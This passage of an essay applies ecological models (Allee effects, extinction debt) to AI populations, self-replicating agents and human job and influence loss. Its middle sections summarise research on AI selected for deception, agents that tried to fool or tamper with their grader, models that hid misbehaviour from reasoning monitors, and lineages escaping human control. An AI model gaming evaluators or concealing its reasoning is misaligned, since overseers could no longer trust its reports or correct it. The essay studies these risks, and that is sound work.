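5. **Access:** it can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computing, robots or an organisation's procedures.

Rana and Singh sum this up as a new safety question, "Can this system become a lineage?" The list is a good test of whether AI can evolve, but a poorer test of whether it is feral. AI would become feral by replicating without permission. A dairy herd inherits traits, varies and undergoes selection, so it is a lineage, but it isn't feral, because the farmer decides which cows breed.

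### Selection by buyers

Tractors replaced working horses without reproducing, because farmers kept ordering more of them. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how the number of newcomers affects the natives, whether the newcomers breed or come from a factory.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay on the history and prospects of AI, says computers could not succeed humans unless they learned to replicate without human help and kept getting better at it. That may be necessary for machines to outlive humanity, but not for them to take people's incomes, because a claims handler loses her job whether the software copies itself or the insurer orders another copy.

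Docile AI can still displace people. From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted many of their tenants to make room for sheep, which were fully domesticated and did what their owners wanted. Boudry may be right that companies breed AI to be obedient and helpful, but obedient AI serves whoever buys it, and the people it replaces are often not the buyers.

Human selection can also produce traits that no buyer wants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. If fooling the evaluators raises a system's score beyond what its real ability earns, selection favours deception as well as ability, even though people control all the reproduction. Harris suggests that objective tests would reduce the risk. The model leaves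 out AI systems that communicate or that adjust their designs to human behaviour, either of which might make deception easier.

### The Allee effect

Feral AI matters more for people's survival than for their jobs, and its growth might depend on how many copies already exist. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, each individual does best when its own species is rare, but some animals do worse when they are rare. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A fall in growth per individual at low numbers is now called an Allee effect, and a strong one creates a minimum population size, below which the population shrinks.

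Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this to AI agents that add to their own numbers without permission. Their growth equation is:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

- N is the number of active agents, and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τ is the average time that one attempt to add agents takes.
- p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds.
- κ is the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing agent.
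- μ is the fraction of agents lost during the time τ, for example because somebody shuts them down.

The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks when p(N) is below it. If agents work separately, their chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are, so the population either grows at every size or shrinks at every size. If they cooperate, p(N) rises with N, so the same agents can die out in a small group but multiply in a large one.

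Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls by a constant proportion each time the population doubles. If p₀ is the chance of success for a tested group of N₀ agents, the critical population is

N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/b)

where b measures how much agents gain from working together. In one of their examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and b is 0.035. Each doubling then cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the population becomes self-sustaining at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 would see it shrink. If better agents raised the success rate at 16 from 10% to 15%, the threshold would drop to about 90.

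Laboratories already run far larger groups than this. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published data on security-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16. Their model doesn't show that any existing population is near a threshold. It also assumes that resources never run short and that large populations lose agents at the same rate as small ones. If defenders notice large groups more easily, the loss rate μ would rise with population size N, and growth could stop again at a larger size.

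People could suffer from an Allee effect too. A profession with few members left may be unable to fill a training course or persuade a university to run one. Recruitment would then fall even if the remaining members earned more as they became rarer.

### Repair as a reason to help people

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models the conditions under which this would be true.

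Its basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a model family or a training method form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year. In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on producing more instances, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour. The aligned share, f, is the fraction of a lineage's instances that provide the service.

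AI's dependence on people does not by itself select for lineages that help them. If one lineage makes people healthier, they can support more AI of every kind, so its competitors benefit without using any of their own resources. Helping gives a lineage an advantage over its competitors only if people favour the lineages that help.

People can do so when something breaks. Instances of a lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. In the model, such a shock occurs with probability p in each generation, after which the instances need repair. People repair an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target repairs.

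Suppose that targeting is perfect and AI cannot repair itself. A lineage that never helps anyone then vanishes at the first shock, however fast it grew before, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next and a single factor of zero wipes out everything. A lineage that helps a little grows more slowly in good times but survives. Helping people works like an insurance premium. If repair is the only thing people offer, selection favours this aligned share:

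f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Here r is 2s − 1, and any result below 0 counts as 0 and any above 1 counts as 1. After a shock, a repair by people yields h_H instances, and each instance yields h_A instances through the lineage's own repairs. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts repairs that people mistakenly give to instances that did not help, and the last subtracts what AI can do for itself.

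With a 2% chance of a shock in each generation and a service that costs 10% of earnings, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy s | AI's own repair capacity relative to people's, h_A/h_H | Aligned share f* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0% |

People who target correctly 85% of the time get nothing in return, even from AI that cannot survive without them. Once AI can do about a fifth of what human repairers can (a ratio of about 0.204), even perfect targeting fails, so better judgment no longer helps much.

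Rewards in normal times can promote alignment more than repair does. If the extra income that people give to aligned instances covers the cost of the service, selection favours full alignment. This is roughly the domestication that Boudry describes, in which customers pay for AI that is useful to them. But "aligned" in Lo and Zhao's model means that the AI benefits the human population. An insurer's AI can earn income by serving the insurer, whether or not it benefits the population.

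The insurance argument also assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others do not. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. If they all made the same choice in each generation, a mixed strategy would lose its advantage, and selection would normally favour a lineage that always helps or one that never does.

### How AI stops needing people

An AI lineage could spend its earnings on learning to repair itself. In the model, helping people yields rh_H/c units of repair for each unit of earnings given up, which is 9 units if targeting is 95% accurate, the service costs 10% and h_H is 1. Selection therefore favours helping people if investment in self-repair yields 8 units, but if it yields 10, the aligned share drops straight to zero. The lineage keeps spending on repair but no longer pays people for it, and an observer who expected help to fade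 gradually as the technology improved would get no warning.

AI can also become less dependent without new technology, simply by becoming more numerous. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, a tenfold increase in the AI population leaves each instance with a tenth as much human help, and h_A/h_H rises tenfold. With the figures in the table and 95% accuracy, raising that ratio from 0.02 to 0.2 reduces the aligned share from 12% to zero. The loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human repair. Otherwise, shocks shrink the population and helping people becomes worthwhile again. Lo and Zhao point out that some repairs aren't limited in this way, since one software patch can fix every copy.

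People may meanwhile stop checking which AI systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the results. If careful people gain no more than careless ones, they do worse overall because only they make the effort, and the habit dies out. If they keep part of the benefit for themselves, the habit can last, but only if enough people already have it, which is another Allee effect. In Lo and Zhao's model, children inherit the habit, so it changes over human generations. Companies could abandon it much faster if a firm that skips evaluations can undercut one that pays for them.

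Punishment can fail to favour real help if it is too weak or too strong. Lo and Zhao give an example without shocks in which helping people reduces growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators are wrong one time in ten. Selection then favours real help only if an instance that fails an evaluation loses between 12% and 56% of its offspring. With a smaller penalty, instances that don't help still grow faster than those that do. With a larger one, pretenders grow fastest, because they always pass, whereas evaluators sometimes fail honest instances by mistake.

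Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which AI models hid their misbehaviour after researchers penalised them for showing it in their reasoning. They also describe a 2026 OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Boudry attributes apparent deception largely to models continuing the kind of story they are given. That explains some laboratory results but fits badly with the OpenAI agents, which were working to raise a score.

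Even real alignment may not last once people lose control. If people then help aligned and self-directed AI equally, and serving people leaves a fully aligned lineage with 5% fewer descendants per generation than a self-directed one, the aligned lineage would fall to about 8% of its original relative size (0.95⁵⁰) after 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation.

### How much help people need to survive

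Selection sets the aligned share at whatever makes an AI lineage grow fastest, which may be less than people need. In Lo and Zhao's model, the growth rate of the human population is

γH + Λ(ν) × (fβ+ − (1 − f)β−)

- γH is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI.
- ν is the number of AI instances per person.
- Λ(ν) is people's exposure to AI, which rises with ν towards a maximum of Λ∞.
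- β+ is the gain in human growth from aligned activity, per unit of exposure.
- β− is the loss from self-directed activity, per unit of exposure.

Suppose AI can outgrow people without their help, so that exposure approaches its maximum. Setting human growth to zero at that point gives the aligned share that people require:

f_req = (β− − γH/Λ∞)/(β+ + β−)

With illustrative values of β+ = 0.3, β− = 0.2 and γH/Λ∞ = 0.04, the share of AI activity that must benefit people to keep their population from shrinking at maximum exposure is (0.2 − 0.04)/0.5 = 0.32, or about a third. In the table above, repair could secure at most 20%. At that level, human growth at maximum exposure is 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06 per unit of exposure, so the human population shrinks even though some AI activity still benefits people.

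With an aligned share of 20%, each unit of exposure lowers human population growth by 0.10, so the population would keep growing at first and would start to shrink only after exposure passed 40% of its maximum. Lo and Zhao also assume that the human population would grow without AI, but birth rates in many countries are now too low for that. If γH/Λ∞ were −0.04 instead of 0.04, the same formula would require an aligned share of 48%.

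In Lo and Zhao's simulations, a larger human population can repair more, so AI gains more from helping people, and the human population grows further. The reverse can happen too. They ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred, with AI that could partly repair itself. Within ten human generations, the aligned share rose above 0.32 in 52% of runs, after which people kept increasing. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI down long enough for people to become numerous. In another, only one shock occurred, and people declined towards extinction.

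When the model's AI could not repair itself at all, the human population fell, AI collapsed for lack of repairs, and people then recovered. AI's complete dependence on people therefore protects them from extinction in this model, even if AI helps them too little. This result doesn't extend to their income or influence, which the model leaves out.

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows most of the values. They usually assume that AI behaviour adjusts to the favoured share at once, but in their simulations the adjustment typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least three centuries. Developers can redesign AI much faster, so over the next few decades their choices and those of their customers probably matter more than selection for repair.

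### People as part of a larger individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could go beyond mutual dependence and merge into a new unit of evolution. Separate organisms have merged before: the complex cells of animals and plants descend from two microbes that came to reproduce as one. Rainey argues that the partners need not seek a merger, because an outside arrangement can make selection act on pairs or groups.

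Rainey supports this with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the experimenters kept the 30 wells whose mixture was closest to equal and started two new wells from each. The green strain grew faster, and it took over completely when the experimenters chose wells at random. When they chose for an equal mixture, both strains were still there after 35 rounds. Selecting for an equal mixture made each strain's success depend on the other, although neither had evolved to cooperate.

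Society could do something similar by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and giving each child a copy of the parents' AI. Families with more successful combinations of person and AI would leave more descendants, and over many human generations this selection would make people and AIs increasingly dependent on each other.

Companies offer a quicker route. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that businesses compete but do not normally reproduce. If AI held a firm's routines, knowledge and decision procedures, somebody could copy them to a new site, where the copy would recruit new staff. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful offspring. Those firms would probably hire and keep people who followed the AI's routines.

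The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, which describes Rainey's work with Michael Hochberg, acknowledges that the idea is speculative. A franchise already copies its procedures from site to site without becoming an organism, and a board of directors can still close it. However, Rainey's account distinguishes losing influence from losing numbers or usefulness, which people often treat as the same thing. When the two ancient microbes merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus, but they are still abundant, and most complex cells cannot live without them. If people ended up in that position, they would still be numerous and useful but would have lost their influence.

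## Extinction debt in ecology

An abundant population can still be doomed. When farmers clear most of a forest, the old trees in the remaining fragments may stand for another century or more, even if too few of their seeds can now take root to replace them. Field studies suggest that an ecological community can look healthy for decades after losing much of its habitat, although it is hard to prove how many of its species are doomed. Such delays are relevant to Davidson's view that work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

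### What counts as a debt

An extinction debt is the number of surviving species that past changes have committed to extinction. Tilman, May and colleagues coined the term in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994). Suppose a meadow has 50 plant species but can support only 40 since a road cut it in half. Its debt is ten species. The relaxation time is how long the meadow takes to lose all ten, and the half-life is how long it takes to lose the first five. Most debts that ecologists study are local, so the ten species might survive in other meadows.

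The ten species count as a debt only if they would die out without any further harm, assuming nobody restores the habitat. If farmers keep ploughing up the meadow, some later losses will be due to the new ploughing.

Unlike an extinction debt, an ordinary decline can stop before the species dies out. A bird that loses a third of its woodland may become a third less common and then stay at that level. But a doomed species may decline too slowly for anyone to notice.

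An extinction threshold is the point past which a population can no longer sustain itself, such as the smallest area of habitat that will support it. Species in an extinction debt have crossed their thresholds but have not yet died out.

Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, call a plant "functionally extinct" if too few individuals remain for it to survive, or if botanists can no longer find any but cannot prove that all are gone. A species in extinction debt need not be rare, and in Tilman and colleagues' model the most common species is the first to be doomed.

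### Why the best competitor goes first

The model divides a habitat into many small sites, each with room for one adult plant. The best competitor's share of the sites changes at this rate:

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

- p is the share of all sites that the species holds.
- D is the share of sites that people have permanently destroyed.
- c is the number of new sites that each occupied site would colonise per year if every site were available.
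- m is the fraction of occupied sites that fall vacant each year because the plant dies.

Other species do not appear in the equation because the best competitor takes over any intact site it reaches, even if a weaker plant already grows there. The weaker species survive by spreading faster and reaching vacant sites first.

Tilman developed this idea to explain a puzzle in Minnesota's prairies. According to *Competition, Colonization, and Temporal Niche Partitioning*, a textbook chapter, soil nitrogen was the only resource for which the main grasses competed strongly. By Tilman's rule, the two best competitors, big and little bluestem, should have eliminated all the other plants. They dominated the prairie, but many other plants grew among them.

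Setting dp/dt to zero and dividing by cp gives the share at which the best competitor settles:

p* = 1 − D − m/c

In an intact habitat D is zero, so the species occupies a share 1 − m/c of the sites. Every percentage point of habitat destroyed lowers that share by one point. The species will therefore eventually die out once people destroy as large a share of the habitat as it originally occupied. The long-run result is the same whether they destroy occupied or empty sites.

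Suppose m is 0.02 and c is 0.025 per year. The species then occupies 1 − 0.02/0.025 = 20% of an intact habitat. A plant lives for 50 years on average and, if every site is available, founds 0.025 × 50 = 1.25 new plants in that time. If people destroy 25% of the sites, a quarter of its seeds land where nothing can grow, and the number of new plants falls to 0.94. The average plant then leaves less than one successor even without crowding, so the species will die out even though three-quarters of the habitat is intact.

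A weaker competitor can gain from habitat destruction. In the textbook's version of the model, each species holds 20% of the sites that better competitors leave empty, so the second-best starts with 16% of all sites. With a quarter of the habitat destroyed and the best competitor gone, it would eventually hold about 24%. Anyone who judged the habitat's health by its total plant cover could therefore miss the loss of its dominant plant.

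Further destruction dooms the other species in order of competitive ability. In the same example, the second-best competitor is doomed when 49% of the habitat is destroyed, the third at 67% and the fourth at 79%. The thresholds keep getting closer together. Raising the destroyed share from 25% to 35% dooms no more species, but raising it from 85% to 95% dooms three.

The order of extinction depends on good competitors being poor colonisers. A plant that was good at both competing and colonising could tolerate much more habitat destruction. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* argues that modern invaders can escape this trade-off because people carry them to new sites.

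### How long the decline takes

The equation also gives the time it takes the species to fall from one share, p₀, to a lower one, p:

t = (1/a) × ln[p₀(a + cp) / (p(a + cp₀))], where a = m − c(1 − D)

Here a is the rate at which the last survivors decline. With 25% of the habitat destroyed, a is 0.00125, or 0.125% per year. If people destroy only empty sites, the species still occupies 20% of the habitat at first, then falls to 10% after 146 years and 1% after 1,255 years. If they also destroy a quarter of its occupied sites, the species drops to 15% immediately but still takes about 1,200 years to reach 1%.

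The table shows how the times depend on the amount of destruction, again assuming that people destroyed only empty sites.

| Habitat destroyed | Eventual share of habitat | Years to fall from 20% to 10% | Years to fall from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 324 | never |
| 20% | 0 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 21% | 0 | 186 | 2,577 |
| 25% | 0 | 146 | 1,255 |
| 50% | 0 | 63 | 336 |

Species that have only just crossed the extinction threshold take the longest to die out. *From habitat decline to collapse* (2024), a mathematical study of habitat loss, shows that decline near the threshold can be arbitrarily slow, so a doomed population appears stable over short periods. Meyer (2018) finds this somewhat reassuring in *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration*, because the debts that are hardest to detect also leave the most time to restore the habitat.

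The times calculated for the last stages are too long for real populations because the equation leaves out chance. In a reserve with 1,000 sites, a share of 1% is ten plants, which one bad winter could kill.

The equation also assumes that each plant colonises new sites as easily when the species is rare as when it is common. Meyer adds an Allee effect, which makes colonisation harder when the species is rare, as might happen if its flowers need pollen from a neighbour. In one example, the species could survive losing up to 60% of its habitat without this effect, but only 20% with it.

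### Scattered and concentrated destruction

In Tilman and colleagues' model, destroyed sites are scattered at random among intact ones, so every plant loses the same share of its seeds. Loehle, in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, argues that this resembles a forest dotted with houses and roads. The model does not describe a forest with one large clearing, where most trees are too far from the edge to lose seeds to it.

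Loehle takes a grid of 100 by 100 sites and destroys a block of 30 by 30, or 9% of the area. Seeds travel only to neighbouring sites. The 120 plants around the edge of the block lose half their seeds and the others lose none, so the 9,100 remaining sites lose an average of 0.66% of their seeds. By the same method, destroying a block of 50 by 50 would remove 25% of the grid, but the remaining sites would lose only about 1.3% of their seeds. The species in the worked example is doomed when it loses 20% of its seeds, so it would easily survive on the remaining sites.

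The debt can also be larger than the original model implies. Slash-and-burn farmers clear small plots that later grow back, so they raise the death rate m without permanently destroying any habitat. In the worked example, the species is doomed once m reaches 0.025, which would happen if farmers cleared an extra one in 200 of its sites each year, even if every plot recovered. Pollution that reduces seed production across a whole region has the same effect as scattered destruction.

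Whether a species is doomed therefore depends on how habitat loss changes the balance between deaths and new arrivals, not just on the share of habitat lost.

### Grasslands and wetlands

Ecologists can rarely wait for a relaxation to finish, so they look for signs that one is still under way. If the number of species in a meadow depends more on the meadow's size 50 years ago than on its current size, the community has probably not finished adjusting to the change.

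Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010), in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, applied this test to 147 remnants of old grassland in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden. They measured each remnant on recent aerial photographs and on older ones, in most cases taken 36 to 49 years earlier. They also measured the similar grassland within two kilometres, 42% to 67% of which had disappeared, depending on the country. Botanists and entomologists then counted the species in each remnant, and the analysis used only the 404 plant and 76 butterfly species that specialise in such grassland.

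The team compared 15 statistical models, covering every combination of past and present area, and scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how strongly the data supported including it. For plants, the past area of the remnant scored 0.97 and no other measure reached 0.6. For butterflies, the present area scored nearly 1 and no other measure reached 0.4. The plants therefore seem to carry an extinction debt, while the butterflies have probably already lost most of the species they were going to lose.

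Lifespan is the obvious explanation. Most of the plants are perennials, which can survive for years in a meadow where their seedlings cannot, whereas butterflies have to breed successfully almost every year. But butterflies also feed on plants and can fly away from poor habitat, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lifespan. If the plants disappear, the butterflies that feed on them will suffer a second round of losses.

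The evidence is weaker within individual countries. Only Germany showed even a faint sign of a plant debt. Krauss and colleagues attribute this to the smaller samples and to the tendency of meadows that were large in the past to be large today, which makes the effects of past and present area hard to separate. Their method can also detect a debt without showing how many species it includes.

Switzerland's wetlands seem a better place to find an extinction debt, because so much habitat has gone. The canton of Zürich had about 13,800 hectares of wetland in 1850 and now has about 1,230, a loss of roughly 90%. For *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants* (2020), Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues surveyed 55 of the 708 surviving wetlands.

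Twenty-seven of these wetlands had kept more than half of their original area, and 88% on average. Jamin and colleagues used them to estimate how many species a wetland of a given size normally supports, then predicted the number in the other 28, which had kept 18% of their area on average. The shrunken wetlands had more long-lived specialist plants than expected for their size, as an extinction debt would imply. Mosses and their relatives showed no such surplus. The two groups of wetlands did not differ measurably in moisture, nutrients or light, so better conditions probably don't explain the extra specialist plants.

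Jamin and colleagues call the debt "possible", which seems right because present area and connectivity explained the number of species better than past area did, the reverse of what Krauss and colleagues found for plants. The role of lifespan is uncertain too. The reported significance levels imply that 20 of the 28 shrunken wetlands had a surplus of long-lived specialists, and probably that 19 had a surplus of short-lived ones. The surplus among specialist plants as a whole, in 22 of the 28, is more convincing.

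### Half-lives

Neither study measured how fast species disappear. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, tried to do so by combining 385 observations from 43 studies of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants. Each observation consisted of two species counts from an isolated remnant, one near the time of isolation and one later.

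Half-lives were longer in larger remnants. The best predictor was the average number of individuals per species before the loss, and the half-life rose roughly with the square root of this number in every group except the invertebrates. If each species has four times as many individuals, the community takes about twice as long to lose half its species. The half-life is measured in generations, so a community of trees would take far more years than a community of mice with the same number of individuals per species.

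For tropical birds in a remnant of 10 square kilometres, the fitted model gives a half-life of 351 years, but the first species disappears within ten years. In a remnant of 1,000 square kilometres, the half-life would be about seven times as long, but the first extinction comes after 32 years. It comes this early because many species are at risk and only one of them has to die out, so a long half-life is no reason to expect a long period without losses.

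The pace of extinction then slows. In Halley and colleagues' model, a remnant has room for a fixed number of individuals, so each species that dies out leaves more room for the others, which become safer. If each species' risk of extinction stayed constant, about 0.1% of species would remain after ten half-lives, but with the square-root relationship, nearly 4% would. A quiet period after a burst of extinctions could mean that little of the debt remains, or only that the most vulnerable species have gone.

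These half-lives are rough. Halley and colleagues found more than a hundred studies but could extract or estimate the necessary figures from only 43, and they often had to take population densities and generation times from other sources. When nobody had recorded the original number of species, they assumed that each remnant had once held every species now found in any of them. This probably overstates the original number, which would make the losses look faster than they were.

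Their formula also gives the time for a community to lose half its species. This equals the time for half the extinctions in the debt to occur only if every species is doomed. The meadow that can still support 40 of its 50 species would reach half its debt after five extinctions, and it would never lose half its species.

### Debts caused by plant invasions

Sax and Gaines report in *Species Invasions and Extinction* that competition from introduced plants has caused few extinctions, even on islands. Extinction debt could explain this if most plant invasions are too recent for the losing species to have died out yet.

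The Mediterranean grasses that took over California's grasslands provide a test of this reply. Many once-widespread native plants there now survive mainly on serpentine, a soil low in nutrients and high in toxic metals such as nickel. According to *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded*, natives outnumber invaders on isolated rocky outcrops of this soil, while the reverse is true in the grassland between them. The outcrops look like a refuge where a weaker competitor can persist.

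Gilbert and Levine (2010), in *Transforming Landscapes*, asked whether such refuges would last. An outcrop can lose a species in a drought, and the species returns only if seeds arrive from another outcrop. An extinction debt arises when these returns are too rare to make up for the losses. This is the same balance that Tilman and colleagues described, but applied to whole outcrops instead of single plants.

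In *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013), Gilbert and Levine combined fieldwork on a Californian reserve with models of how populations in separate patches persist. Gilbert, quoted in the University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, describes "islands of native plants" surrounded by exotics. The study found that the exotic grasses shrink the usable area of the outcrops where native plants grow, so each native population produces fewer seeds and is more likely to die out. The grasses also make it harder for native plants to spread between outcrops, because a seed that lands on the ground in between can no longer start a population there. In the models, native species that were certain to disappear could take hundreds of years to do so.

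The grasses have been spreading for about two centuries. If extinction takes 400 years, botanists would expect to find very few extinctions so far, whether or not the native species are doomed. The lack of extinctions therefore neither proves that competition is harmless nor supports the debt. The case for the debt rests on the field measurements and the models, and nobody will be able to check the predicted extinctions for a long time.

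It is also uncertain how much of this debt is due to competition. In the fencing experiment by HilleRisLambers and colleagues, native plants competed successfully with the Mediterranean grasses until cattle arrived. If grazing allowed the grasses to dominate, it may have caused the extinction debt of the natives on the outcrops as much as the grasses did.

Downey and Richardson think that ecologists pay too much attention to extinction itself. They describe six thresholds on the way to it. A population crosses the first when it loses more individuals than it gains, and a species crosses the sixth when its last seed dies. They know of no native plant that alien plants alone have driven to extinction, but they find plenty of evidence that alien plants push natives past the earlier thresholds.

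At a site in New Zealand, botanists could no longer find 24% of the native plant species after 26 years of invasion by the climber *Clematis vitalba*. The site lost 37% of its herb species, 24% of its shrub and small tree species, and none of its tall tree species. Tall trees may be immune to the climber, or they may live longer than 26 years.

Counting seedlings can help to distinguish these possibilities. In the United States, plots where an invasive honeysuckle, *Lonicera maackii*, covered more than about 15% of the ground consistently had fewer than one native tree seedling per two square metres. Mature trees could stand over such plots for decades with too few young trees to replace them. Whether these tree populations will die out depends on how many seedlings a forest needs, which may be fewer than it normally has.

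### How far anyone can measure a debt

Many estimates of extinction debt come from species-area curves, which show how the number of species rises with the area surveyed. A common form is S = kAᶻ, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and k and z are constants. If z is 0.25, destroying 90% of a forest should leave 0.1⁰·²⁵ = 56% of its species. Researchers subtract the number of species that have already disappeared from the predicted loss and treat the remainder as the debt. In a forest of 100 species that has lost ten so far, the predicted loss of 44 implies a debt of 34.

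In *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell object to the first step. Surveyors add a species to the curve when they find its first individual, but loggers eliminate it only when they remove the last one, which generally takes a larger area. Using the curve in reverse to predict extinctions therefore overestimates the loss. The effect on the debt can be large because the debt is only the part of the eventual loss that hasn't happened yet. If the true eventual loss in the example were 25 species instead of 44, the debt would be 15, less than half the original estimate.

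He and Hubbell's argument is compatible with extinction debts. It concerns species that disappear because all their individuals lived in the destroyed area, whereas a debt consists of species that survive the destruction in numbers or conditions that cannot sustain them. The argument is also weaker against Jamin and colleagues, who compared whole wetlands of different sizes instead of extrapolating from small samples of one large wetland.

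Missing baselines are a more general problem. The most direct way to find an extinction debt is to compare old and new species counts from the same place, but few places have old counts. Researchers mostly have old maps and photographs, which show the habitat but not the species in it. Jamin and colleagues used the wetlands that had shrunk least as their baseline. Many wetlands near them had also disappeared, so the baseline wetlands may have extinction debts of their own. If so, the true surplus of species in the shrunken wetlands is larger than it seems.

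Liao, Peng and Chen (2022), in *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started…*, compared the present ranges of more than 16,000 species of mammals, amphibians and reptiles with reconstructed forest cover for every year from 1500 to 1992. The present number of species in each place fitted forest cover well for years up to the mid-nineteenth century, but less and less well for later years. Liao and colleagues conclude that extinction debts have been building up since the mid-nineteenth century.

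Their result is suggestive, but they concede that the method is weaker than one based on past species counts. The trend was also reversed in tropical and subtropical broadleaf forests, where present species matched recent forest cover better than forest cover in earlier centuries. They offer several possible reasons, including less past disturbance, and suspect that the exception is temporary. A method that can explain either trend after the fact has the weakness Cole saw in the exclusion principle.

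Even with good counts, an observer may not be able to tell a doomed species from one that will survive at a lower level. In the worked example, the species dies out if 25% of the habitat is destroyed, but eventually settles at 5% of the habitat if 15% is destroyed. After 50 years it would hold 15.1% of the habitat in the first case and 16.9% in the second, and after a century 12.0% and 14.8%. A botanist returning every decade would see a slow decline in both places, and could easily find that the safer population had done worse in a dry year.

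Extinction is especially hard to confirm in plants because a species can survive as seeds in the soil after all its visible plants have died. Downey and Richardson report that the seeds of some species may last more than 400 years.

The two cases differ in the species' invasion growth rate, which is its growth rate when rare. The rate is +0.125% a year with 15% of the habitat destroyed and −0.125% with 25% destroyed. An ecologist could try to measure it directly by following small groups of plants in parts of the habitat where the species is scarce. But because one in 50 plants dies each year, detecting a change of about one plant in 800 would take a very large sample.

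## Whether people's position can outlast what supports it

People may also keep a position for years after losing what supported it. A committed loss, the human counterpart of an extinction debt, is a loss of income, influence or numbers that present conditions already imply but that has not yet appeared. As a formula:

committed loss = H − H*(A)

- H is what people hold now: their earnings from work, the decisions they can shape or reverse, or their numbers.
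- A is AI as it is today, at today's prices.
- H*(A) is what people would hold if AI stopped improving now and every firm, court and ministry finished adjusting to it.

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers, but today's software would leave work for only 40. The committed loss is 60 jobs. If next year's software leaves work for only ten, another 30 jobs are a new loss, like the species that disappear because farmers keep ploughing a meadow. Halting AI development today would save those 30 jobs but not the 60. A forecast that better AI will displace people can therefore be right even if the committed loss is zero. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is one such forecast, because it results from machines taking on new tasks.

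A committed loss exists only if all of these premises are true:

1. Present AI can already replace people at a lower total cost, including the cost of supervision, mistakes and reorganisation.
2. Something keeps the old arrangement going for now.
3. That something will run out without any further change in AI.
4. Adjustment destroys more than it creates. The 60 claims handlers may find other work that pays as well, and H* could even be higher than H.

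Premise 1 is hard to check from outside. An insurer that keeps all its claims handlers may be slow to change, or it may have found that the software makes expensive mistakes.

### Delays and lasting supports

Premise 3 depends on what keeps the old arrangement in place. A useful test is whether the protection passes to the next person when the current holder leaves.

Employment contracts and tenure usually fail this test. A tenured professor can keep her job until she retires, but the university can then leave the post empty. If the professors' ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career and the university replaces nobody, a quarter of the posts disappear in 10 years and half in 20. Many employers would choose retirement over dismissal anyway, because it avoids severance pay and strikes. Everyone who has a job keeps it, and the loss falls on young people who would otherwise have been hired.

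Habit also only delays displacement. Some customers phone a person because they always have, but their children may never start. A preference for people can last longer than a habit. Patients who have tried an AI doctor and still pay extra for a human one support the profession for as long as there are enough of them.

Professional licensing passes the test, because a law that only a pharmacist may approve a prescription protects future pharmacists too. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, expects such legal barriers to help raise wages, although he thinks people would keep their economic value without them. A licensing requirement can last as long as the legislature wants it to, but it may protect very few jobs, because if AI does the checking, one pharmacist could approve as many prescriptions as 50 do now.

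Property rights also pass the test. Heirs inherit shares and land whether or not anyone needs their labour, so property can support an income indefinitely. But it doesn't help people who own none, and it requires courts that enforce the owner's claim.

A constitution gives the vote to each new generation and is usually hard to amend. But it works only if officials, judges and soldiers obey it, and some of them obey because they are citizens themselves. If AI systems replaced these officials, judges and soldiers, the government could ignore the constitution without amending it.

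### Working horses

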